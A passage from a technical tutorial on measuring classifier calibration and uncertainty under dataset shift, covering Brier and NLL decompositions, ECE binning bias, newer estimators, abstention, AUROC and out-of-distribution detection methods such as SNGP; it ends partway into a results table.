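Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $4(p - q)$, which is zero only at $p = q$, so honest reporting is the unique best strategy. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for NLL.

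The Brier score would reward overconfidence if it used absolute differences instead of squares. The expected score would then be $2q(1-p) + 2(1-q)p$, which is a straight line in $p$. With $q = 0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 would score 0.84, while a report of 1 would get a better (lower) score of 0.60.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. With ten equally common classes, such a model would give each class a probability of 0.1 for every image and be right 10% of the time.

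Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, always with confidence 0.99, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes. Its ECE is 0.09, which is worse than that of the useless model that gives every class probability 0.1. But it does much better on proper scoring rules, with a Brier score of about 0.198 against 0.9 and an NLL of about 0.689 against 2.303.

ECE is still useful because a proper score mixes calibration with other qualities. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argues that a benchmark needs a single number that measures calibration alone, and that the Brier score isn't one. However, the calibration part of the Brier score can be separated from the rest.

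### Splitting the Brier score

Collect all the inputs for which a model outputs the same predictive distribution $p$, and let $c$ be the list of how often each class is actually correct among them. A calibrated model has $c = p$. Let $y$ be the correct answer for one of these inputs, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The squared distance between $p$ and $y$ expands to

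$$\lVert p - y\rVert^2 = \lVert p - c\rVert^2 + 2\,(p - c)\cdot(c - y) + \lVert c - y\rVert^2$$

Averaging over the collected inputs removes the middle term, because the average of $y$ is $c$ by definition. The last term averages to $\sum_k c_k(1 - c_k)$. Averaging again over all the distributions that the model outputs gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - c\rVert^2}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k c_k(1 - c_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

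Reliability is the squared calibration error over all classes. Lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Refinement measures how mixed the true classes are within each group of inputs that the model gives the same predicted probabilities. It is zero if every group contains a single class, and it doesn't change if the model assigns different probabilities to the same groups.

Ovadia and colleagues further split refinement into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is $\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the overall frequency of class $k$. It depends only on the test set, so it is the same for every method. Resolution is the average squared distance between $c$ and $\pi$, and higher is better. A model that always returns the class frequencies has a reliability of zero because it is calibrated, and a resolution of zero because it is uninformative.

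Splitting the Brier score into reliability and refinement shows why it gets worse under shift. On the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues traced most of the deterioration to reliability. If refinement had been responsible, rescaling the probabilities could not have helped, because the models would have lost the information needed to tell the classes apart.

Every proper scoring rule splits in this way, with its own measure of distance. For NLL, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $c$ to $p$, and the refinement part is the entropy of $c$, which measures how evenly $c$ spreads over the classes.

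### Three models compared

Suppose three models classify examples from two equally common classes, and each model is as accurate on one class as on the other. Model A is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is also right 70% of the time, but always has a confidence of 0.70. Model C is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
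| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | **80%** |
| ECE | 0.25 | **0** | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.545 | 0.420 | **0.365** |
| – reliability | 0.125 | 0 | 0.045 |
| – refinement | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.320 |
| NLL | 0.935 | **0.611** | 0.640 |
| – calibration part | 0.324 | 0 | 0.140 |
| – refinement part | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.500 |

For A, a right answer has a Brier score of $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ and a wrong one has a score of $2 \times 0.95^2 = 1.805$. The average is $0.7 \times 0.005 + 0.3 \times 1.805 = 0.545$. A's reliability is $2 \times (0.95 - 0.70)^2 = 0.125$, and its refinement is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.420$.

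B has better ECE and NLL, while C has better accuracy and a better Brier score. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, but they rank B and C differently because they weight class separation and overconfidence differently. C separates the classes better, which lowers its Brier score by 0.100 and its NLL by 0.110. Its overconfidence raises its Brier score by only 0.045 but its NLL by 0.140, because NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

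C is the better model for anyone who can recalibrate it. Temperature scaling with $T$ of about 2.1 would lower its confidence to 0.80 and give it a Brier score of 0.320 and an NLL of 0.500, both better than B's. A needs a temperature of about 3.5, which would make it identical to B.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log-likelihoods are comparable only when every method uses its own best temperature. They show that the best-scoring ensembling method can change with the temperature. To find each method's temperature without giving up training data, they split the test set in half, fit it on one half and score the method on the other. They average the results over five random splits.

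Their rule applies to clean data. Under shift, it makes more sense to report each method with and without a temperature fitted on clean images, because fitting a new temperature at each severity would remove much of the miscalibration that the benchmark is meant to measure.

Even at the best temperature, NLL is largely a measure of accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy, and above 0.95 after choosing the best temperature for each model. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) therefore fitted a straight line predicting each model's NLL from its classification error and plotted how far the model lay above or below the line. They did the same for the Brier score. A model below the line has better probabilities than its accuracy would suggest. This adjustment is sensible for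 a large collection of models, but a line fitted to only seven methods would be unreliable.

### How the bins affect ECE

The formula for ECE doesn't fix the number of bins or where their edges lie. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their edges are closer together where predictions are common.

The three main sources for this benchmark define the bins for ECE differently. Ovadia and colleagues write the formula for any set of bins and note that the estimation error is about the same in every bin if the edges are quantiles of the held-out predictions. Nado and colleagues define ECE in the library with equal-width bins. Minderer and colleagues use 100 equal-mass bins, so each bin holds 400 predictions from their 40,000 clean ImageNet test images. ECE values from the three sources are therefore not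 directly comparable, even for the same network.

Binning can hide calibration error because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 98% of the time. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each half, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its measured gap is zero. With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it.

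Second, small bins are noisy, and noise raises the measured error because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. If a perfectly calibrated model made 10,000 test predictions, all with confidences very close to 0.70, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.014 with 15 equal-mass bins and about 0.037 with 100. If its confidence and accuracy were both about 0.95, the figures would be roughly 0.007 and 0.017.

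So the bias depends on the model's accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derive this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In a bin with $n_i$ predictions, the noise adds an average of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\big(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A, C]\big)$$

to the squared gap, where $A$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The first term is largest when the model is right half the time, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The last term also helps accurate models, whose confidence tends to follow correctness more closely.

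Minderer and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) for a family of ResNet models after temperature scaling and found an almost linear relation between ECE and classification error. Whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. They recommend looking at accuracy and ECE together, because the set of models that no other model beats on both rarely changed with the choice of bins.

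This matters for a shift benchmark because corruption lowers accuracy. With 10,000 images and 15 equal-mass bins, a model that stayed perfectly calibrated at every severity would still see its measured ECE rise by about 0.01 as its accuracy fell from 96% to 50%. That is far too small to explain the main result of 2019, since the unmodified network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 had lower and upper quartiles of 0.057 and 0.288. But it does cast doubt on a ranking of two methods whose scores differ by 0.01.

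On corrupted data, the evaluator must also choose whether to keep the bin edges at the confidence quantiles of the clean predictions or recompute them for each test set. With fixed edges, the bins stop holding equal numbers of predictions once corruption lowers the confidence. Recomputing the edges keeps the numbers equal, but the bins then cover different confidence ranges at each severity. Recomputing seems better for estimating ECE, while fixed edges suit a plot that follows predictions of a given confidence as corruption increases.

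### Research on better estimators

Measuring an estimator's bias requires knowing the true calibration error, which cannot be calculated from real data. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulated data instead. They fitted two curves to the outputs of each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, one for how common each confidence was and one for the accuracy at each confidence. These curves determine the true error exactly. They then drew artificial predictions from the curves, estimated the error from those predictions and compared the results over 1,000 draws.

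The usual estimator of calibration error, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-mass bins did consistently better. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are highly confident about most images, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin, leaving too few in the others for a stable estimate of accuracy.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two alternatives, both with equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator, from earlier work on weather forecasting, estimates how much noise adds to the measured calibration error in each bin and subtracts that amount. Their own method, the monotonic sweep, starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The debiased estimator worked better for perfectly calibrated models, while the monotonic sweep worked better for realistic, miscalibrated networks.

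The sweep relies on the assumption that a model's accuracy rises with its confidence. Roelofs and colleagues explicitly set aside differences between the training and test data when they justify this assumption. It could fail under severe corruption, for example if noise makes a network highly confident in one wrong class. The sweep would then stop early with very few bins and could miss much of the calibration error, so the debiased estimator looks safer for severely corrupted data.

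The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method an evaluator selects. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods. With the usual estimator, they picked the best method, as judged by their fitted curves, for three networks. With the sweep, they did so for seven. They also estimated that detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points takes more than 10,000 predictions, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points show up reliably. Each corrupted version of CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images, so an ECE of 0.02 on one of them is weak evidence of any miscalibration.

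Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, take a different approach. They define calibration error as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower a proper score:

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(p, Y)] - \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(g(p), Y)]$$

Here $g$ is any function that turns the model's predicted probabilities into new ones. For model A, the best recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.545 to 0.420, and the difference of 0.125 is its reliability. No fixed proper score gives the absolute gap that ECE measures, but Berta and colleagues show that a score which changes with the prediction does. For top-class confidence, the estimate becomes

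$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n\,(a_n - \hat{p}_n)$$

where $\hat{p}_n$ is the confidence and $a_n$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The sign $s_n$ is $+1$ if the recalibration function puts the true accuracy above the confidence and $-1$ if it puts it below. The function only has to get the direction right, which is easier than finding the true accuracy itself.

Berta and colleagues fit the function on four fifths of the test predictions, score the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. A poor function can then only lower the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate calibration error, whereas binned ECE tends to overstate it.

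They tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers, replacing the real labels with ones drawn from known probabilities. With two classes, most estimators that fit and score on the same predictions overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13 to 34%. But the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. For errors over the full multiclass distribution, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of five estimators, although its typical estimate of the absolute error was 72% of the true value.

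For the standard top-class ECE, switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins probably brings most of the benefit. An evaluator who wants to score all the classes at once has good reason to use V-ECE. Those tests used tabular data, and many of the two-class models were already well calibrated. How the estimators compare on heavily corrupted images, where the errors are much larger, is still an open question.

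Changing the bins does not always make calibration error reliable for comparing methods. Thresholded adaptive calibration error uses equal-mass bins, includes every class and ignores probabilities below a cut-off. Ashukha and colleagues found that its ranking of ensembling methods on CIFAR-100 changed with both the cut-off and the number of bins.

Calibration can also be measured without bins. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* describes plotting a running total of the differences between observed outcomes and predicted probabilities. With predictions sorted by confidence, a flat stretch means good calibration and a slope shows the size of the error. If confidences are subtracted from outcomes, model A's line would fall by an average of 0.25 per prediction.

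### Overconfidence and underconfidence

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.95 has an ECE of 0.25, and so does a model that is right 95% of the time with confidence 0.70. In a clinic that refers low-confidence scans to a doctor, the first model would let many mistakes through, while the second would refer many scans it had read correctly.

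The simplest remedy is to also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is $+0.25$ for A and $-0.25$ for the other model. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this difference, so it can't replace ECE. A large ECE with a difference near zero means the model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Berta and colleagues offer a more exact version, which splits the absolute error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total.

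Minderer and colleagues use the best temperature for each test set to measure the direction of miscalibration. A temperature above 1 means that the model was overconfident on that set, and one below 1 means that it was underconfident. They compute this temperature only to diagnose the model, so the objection to refitting temperatures on corrupted data doesn't apply.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident matters especially under shift, where most models drift towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues found that the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on clean ImageNet images. Such a model can have a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones, because the drift offsets its underconfidence. Someone looking only at ECE might conclude that corruption had improved the model's probabilities. After temperature scaling on clean images, the family's calibration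 error rose with corruption, as it did for other models.

### Reading the 2019 tables

Three slips in the 2019 paper can mislead anyone who compares new results with it.

The printed formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but the scores in the tables evidently omit this division. Dividing would cap the score at 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and at 0.002 on ImageNet, yet the tables contain values as high as 0.747 and 0.938. A researcher who follows the printed formula will get CIFAR-10 scores ten times too small and may mistake the difference for a large improvement. Ashukha and colleagues also define the score with the division, so comparing scores between papers requires checking which convention each paper uses.

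The quartile labels for NLL on CIFAR-10 are reversed. For the unmodified network, the 25th percentile is listed as 2.356 and the 75th as 0.578, but a lower quartile can't exceed an upper one. Swapping the two rows corrects this. The medians are unaffected, and the NLL rows for ImageNet and the advertising data are in the right order. Someone probably calculated the quartiles of the log-likelihood and then changed the sign.

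The last slip is in the definition of ECE, which bins each prediction by the probability of the correct class when it should use that of the predicted class. Taken literally, the formula would put all of model B's right answers in one bin and all its wrong answers in another. B would then have an ECE of 0.42 despite being perfectly calibrated, and A would score better, at 0.32. This looks like a misprint, since the ECE values in the tables are far too low to have come from this formula.

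The tables also pool all the corrupted versions of a dataset, so their quartiles mix mild and severe corruption. Ovadia and colleagues separate the severities in their box plots, which is a better way to report results.

### A template for reporting results

In those plots, each method has one box per severity. The box shows the quartiles over the 16 corruption types, and the whiskers extend to the lowest and highest values. The clean test set has a single mean. A table can hold the same information: one column for clean data, one for each severity from 1 to 5, and in each cell the median over corruption types followed by the quartiles and the extremes. The rows would be:

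| Score | State alongside it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Number of images per test set |
| NLL | Natural or other logarithm; with and without a temperature fitted on clean data |
| Brier score | Summed over classes or divided by their number |
| Reliability and refinement | How similar predictions were grouped |
| ECE | Equal width or equal mass, number of bins, any bias correction |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | Positive means overconfident |

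On real data, a model rarely outputs exactly the same distribution twice, so the evaluator has to group similar ones to estimate $c$. Reliability therefore has the same estimation problems as ECE.

Variation between training runs belongs in a separate figure from variation across corruption types. If an evaluator pools the two into one spread, a reader can't tell an unstable method from one that handles fog well and noise badly.

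The boxes of two methods will often overlap, but this does not by itself mean that the methods perform equally well, because much of the spread comes from some corruptions being harder than others for every method. Since all the methods are tested on the same corrupted images, the evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's for each corruption type, then report the median difference and the number of types on which each method scores better. A method that is better by 0.02 on all 16 types has a consistent advantage, even if its box covers almost the same range as the other method's.

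## Scoring inputs outside the known classes

Accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE all need a correct label, which an input outside the known classes does not have. If an evaluator counted every answer as wrong, accuracy would be zero for every model and ECE would equal the model's average confidence. With ten classes, average confidence is at least 0.1, so even the most cautious model would look miscalibrated. NLL would be undefined, because the model assigns no probability to "none of these".

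Evaluators measure how uncertain a model is about inputs outside the known classes, and whether it is more uncertain about them than about inputs from the known classes.

### Confidence and predictive entropy

The simplest measure is confidence, but it uses only the largest probability. Predictive entropy uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p(k)\log p(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share, reaching 2.303 for ten classes. Two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If a ten-class model gives "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.693. If it gives "cat" 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the entropy is 1.792.

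In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue for spreading probability evenly across the classes on unfamiliar inputs. They consider an adversary who sees the model's prediction and then picks the true class that makes its score worst. With ten classes, a prediction made with confidence 0.99 can get a Brier score of about 1.98, while an even spread always gets 0.9, the lowest worst-case score possible. They add that this strategy is conservative. CIFAR-10 has no "pickup truck" class, but for a picture of one, "truck" is still a more sensible answer than "frog".

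A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image has the highest possible entropy on unknown inputs, but it can't distinguish them from known ones. Ovadia and colleagues therefore plot histograms of entropy for both kinds of input together. The less the histograms overlap, the more easily a threshold can separate known from unknown inputs.

### How abstention changes accuracy and coverage

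A system can abstain, or withhold its answer, when its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. To measure the effect of abstention, Ovadia and colleagues mix known and unknown inputs, discard the predictions below the threshold and compute accuracy on the rest, counting every answer to an unknown input as a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 inputs include 800 from known classes and 200 from unknown ones, and a model classifies 720 of the 800 correctly. Raising the threshold might have these effects:

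| Threshold | Known, right | Known, wrong | Unknown | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 80 | 200 | 100% | 72.0% |
| 0.7 | 640 | 40 | 80 | 76% | 84.2% |
| 0.9 | 520 | 12 | 28 | 56% | 92.9% |

At 0.9 the system avoids 240 of its 280 mistakes but also withholds 200 correct answers. A hospital with enough doctors to review the withheld cases might accept that, while a busy one might prefer 0.7.

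These accuracies also depend on the proportion of unknown inputs. With 800 unknown inputs instead of 200, and the same share of them above the threshold, accuracy at 0.9 would drop to 80.7%. Curves from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same proportion.

### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require a threshold or depend on the mix of known and unknown inputs. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen known input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown one. If three known inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unknown inputs have 0.70 and 0.40, the known input has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Evaluators can use entropy or another uncertainty score in place of confidence.

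AUROC, like the AUC scores for the eye scans, depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, but temperature scaling can change that ranking. For example, a ten-class model might classify two images. On the first, one rival class has a logit 1 below the top logit and the other eight are 10 below. On the second, all nine rivals are 4 below. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.73 for the first image and 0.86 for the second. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.60 and 0.45, so the order has reversed. This can't happen with two classes.

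Some studies instead compute AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on known classes, which predicts how well abstention works when no unknown inputs arrive. A method can do well on this measurement and badly at detecting unknown inputs, or the reverse.

### The 2019 experiments

Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on inputs outside the known classes in four settings. In the first, networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, received images of letters from Not-MNIST. Most methods gave predictions with very low entropy and high confidence on the letters. SVI was the most uncertain, even though it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. The methods ranked differently on the larger datasets, so the MNIST results were a poor guide to them.

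For CIFAR-10 models, the unknown inputs were images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on these images, but it was not the best calibrated method under heavy corruption. The upper quartile of its ECE on corrupted images was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for deep ensembles. This is probably because a temperature above 1 flattens every prediction, whether or not the image belongs to a known class. Ensembles combined high entropy on the house numbers with high accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is harder than achieving high entropy alone. Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI did worse than the unmodified network.

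In the text experiment, a small recurrent network classified posts from ten known discussion groups in the 20 Newsgroups dataset with 95.5% accuracy. The unknown inputs were posts from the other ten groups and sentences from LM1B, a large collection of general text that is further from the training data. As desired, most methods had their highest entropy on LM1B and their lowest on the known groups. But only ensembles consistently gave higher uncertainty on posts from the held-out groups, and they also had the best accuracy at a given confidence threshold. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise uncertainty on those posts.

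Last-layer SVI's entropy histograms separated known from unknown text more clearly than the unmodified network's, but it made more mistakes at high confidence, especially on LM1B. An evaluator needs both the histogram and the confidence-threshold plot, because the histogram shows where most inputs lie, while a high threshold keeps only the few most confident.

The hardest test used DNA sequences from bacteria. The classifiers learned to identify 10 bacterial classes with about 80% accuracy, and then received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Ensembles did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even for the ensembles, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with confidence of 0.9 or above were correct on this mix.

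### SNGP and distance from the training data

An ordinary network's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, not from the training data. Suppose the training examples form a cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs, with a straight boundary between them. A point far out on the cat side may be nothing like any cat in the training set, but the network will still classify it as a cat with confidence close to 1. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members draw similar boundaries.

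In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this within a single network. Their method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), makes two changes.

The first replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that is certain near its training examples and uncertain away from them. The layer receives the network's internal description of an input, $h(x)$, and measures the similarity of two inputs by

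$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2\right)$$

This is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for distant ones. Comparing every pair of training examples would take too long, so SNGP turns each description into a list of 1,024 random cosine features, $\Phi(x)$, and computes a variance for the logit of each class:

$$\mathrm{var}(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \Phi(x), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

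Here $\Phi_i$ is the feature list of training example $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the class for that example. Each training example enlarges $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the direction of its features, which lowers the variance for similar inputs. An input unlike any training example keeps a high variance. The program draws logits from a normal distribution with this variance and averages the resulting probabilities to make a prediction, so a high variance makes the predicted probabilities more even across classes.

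The second change protects the distances themselves. An ordinary network can give a strange image almost the same internal description as a familiar one, and then no output layer could tell them apart. In a residual network, each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalization rescales the weights after each training step to limit how much $g$ can stretch distances. If that factor is at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, and there are $L-1$ blocks, then

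$$(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le (1+\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Different inputs therefore keep different representations, but the guarantee is weak in a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the network could still shrink the distance between two inputs to about a thousandth of its original size.

On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. The 2020 and 2022 papers measured how well it detects unknown images, with these results:

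| Method | SVHN, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | SVHN, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.902 |

The 2020 columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking score that, unlike the AUROC in the 2022 columns, depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs. In 2020, SNGP beat the ensemble on both datasets, where the ensemble scored 0.964 and 0.888. But the 2020 paper used an uncertainty score that its researchers had found to favour distance-aware models. In 2022, with plain confidence as the score, SNGP's advantage over the plain network was much smaller, and the Gaussian process layer did just as well without spectral normalization.

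SNGP also did well on language. Liu and colleagues trained a text model to recognise requests for 150 services and tested whether it could spot requests for anything else. SNGP's AUROC was 0.969, against 0.897 for the plain model.

A recent independent comparison was less favourable to SNGP. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software package for uncertainty methods and test 23 of them. On CIFAR-10, SNGP's average AUROC on far-domain images was 0.884, below the plain network's 0.912, and it also trailed the plain network on ImageNet. They generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it but used a smaller network for CIFAR-10 than Liu and colleagues did, so better tuning might help SNGP. Still, its published gains may not carry over to a new network, so they are worth checking there.

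### Near and far unknown inputs

Unknown inputs vary in how closely they resemble the known classes. For a CIFAR-10 model, researchers usually treat SVHN as far and CIFAR-100, whose classes include pickup trucks and many animals, as near. The choice of unknown inputs can affect the score more than the choice of method. *VOLTA* (2026), which proposes a calibration method, reports an AUROC of 0.90 for telling CIFAR-100 images from random noise. On Tiny ImageNet, with half the classes treated as unknown, the method's AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance, and the strongest rivals scored slightly lower.

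The ranking of methods can also change with the choice of unknown inputs. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, DDU, which measures how common an input's internal description is among the training data, beat the plain network on far images by 0.798 to 0.779 but lost on near images by 0.681 to 0.777. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise found that detectors' measured performance depended on which ImageNet and scene classes were labelled unknown.

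Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, replaced the two categories with 11 levels of difficulty. They took classes from ImageNet-21k and removed any that overlapped with the 1,000 known ones, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear". For each remaining class, they computed a model's average confidence on 150 images. They sorted the classes by that average, formed groups of 1,000 classes at evenly spaced points from easiest to hardest, and tested the model on 50 other images per class.

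Across 525 classifiers, detection of unknown classes got worse as difficulty rose, and was near chance at the hardest level. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, since the hardest group contains the unknown classes that the model is most confident about. The groups also differ between models, so two models at the same level may be tested on different images, but this keeps the test from being biased against one architecture. An earlier set of unknown images, ImageNet-O, was tailored so closely to ResNet-50's weaknesses that every other model did better on it.

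For some near classes, what counts as a mistake depends on the application. All the classifiers labelled more than half the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known species that viceroys closely resemble. This error would be serious in a butterfly survey but harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs. An evaluator should choose unknown inputs that the system is likely to receive and report near and far results separately, because an average would hide a case like DDU's.

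### Whether good calibration implies good detection or abstention

Calibration depends on the confidence values themselves, while detection and abstention depend on how those values rank the predictions. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference with two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always has confidence 0.95, so its ECE is zero, but an investor can't use its confidence to avoid the mistakes. The other is right only 40% of the time, with confidence 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, but an investor who acts only on the predictions with confidence 0.6 never loses.

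Real models are less extreme. The same paper reports tests of 523 ImageNet classifiers on clean images. Models that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones tended to have lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44. But the correlation varied by architecture. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, where better ranking went with worse calibration.

Models differed greatly in how accurate they could be when allowed to abstain. One vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images. Another model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% however few images it answered, because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers.

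Good abstention on known classes does not guarantee good detection either. In the 523-classifier study, Monte Carlo dropout consistently made abstention worse. In the companion study of unknown classes, the same method improved detection, but most of the gain came from scoring with entropy instead of confidence, and less came from the repeated passes.

A method can also detect unknown classes well when its calibration is terrible. In the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, IsoMax+ had the best AUROC of the single networks on CIFAR-100 images, at 0.918, but its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.525 because it was severely underconfident. *VOLTA* reports a milder version of this pattern, in which two methods had higher AUROC than the paper's own method but considerably worse calibration.

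Improving calibration on familiar data does not always help with unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) reports that uncertainty estimates sometimes reflected errors on unfamiliar inputs better before recalibration than after.

Hofman and colleagues report abstention and detection results together on ImageNet. Their abstention score is accuracy on the answered images, averaged over abstention rates from zero to nearly 100%.

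| Method | Abstention | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Deep ensemble | **0.935** | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | **0.800** | **0.828** |

Temperature scaling improved detection but made abstention worse. It can't change which answers are right, so the lower abstention score suggests that it made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The 523-classifier study found that scaling usually improved this ranking but tended to worsen it for models with a fitted temperature above 1, which might explain the disagreement.

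The credal wrapper in the last row uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks assigns to each class, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. This change in scoring alone raised near AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800.

Total entropy, the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, their predictions match, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, their predictions disagree, which is a better sign that the image is unfamiliar. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so total entropy is 0.693 in both. Mutual information is total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It is zero in the first case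 and 0.637 in the second.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information was the most reliable of three related measures for detecting unknown inputs. For abstention, the best measure was one that matched how the task penalises mistakes. An evaluator therefore has to name the uncertainty score as well as the method, since the same trained ensemble can rank differently under different scores.

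## How the methods compare as corruption grows

The 2019 experiments are still the usual reference point for how uncertainty methods behave under dataset shift. Gillis and Trappenberg call them "the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade most gracefully". The appendix tables support this claim for images but less so for the advertising data, and they contradict some statements in the paper's text.

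For each score, the tables give the quartiles over all the corrupted versions of a dataset. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each have 80 corrupted versions, so about 20 versions of each dataset have a calibration error above the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues computed the quartiles separately for each method, so dropout's upper quartile might come from heavy frost and the ensemble's from moderate noise.

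### CIFAR-10

| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
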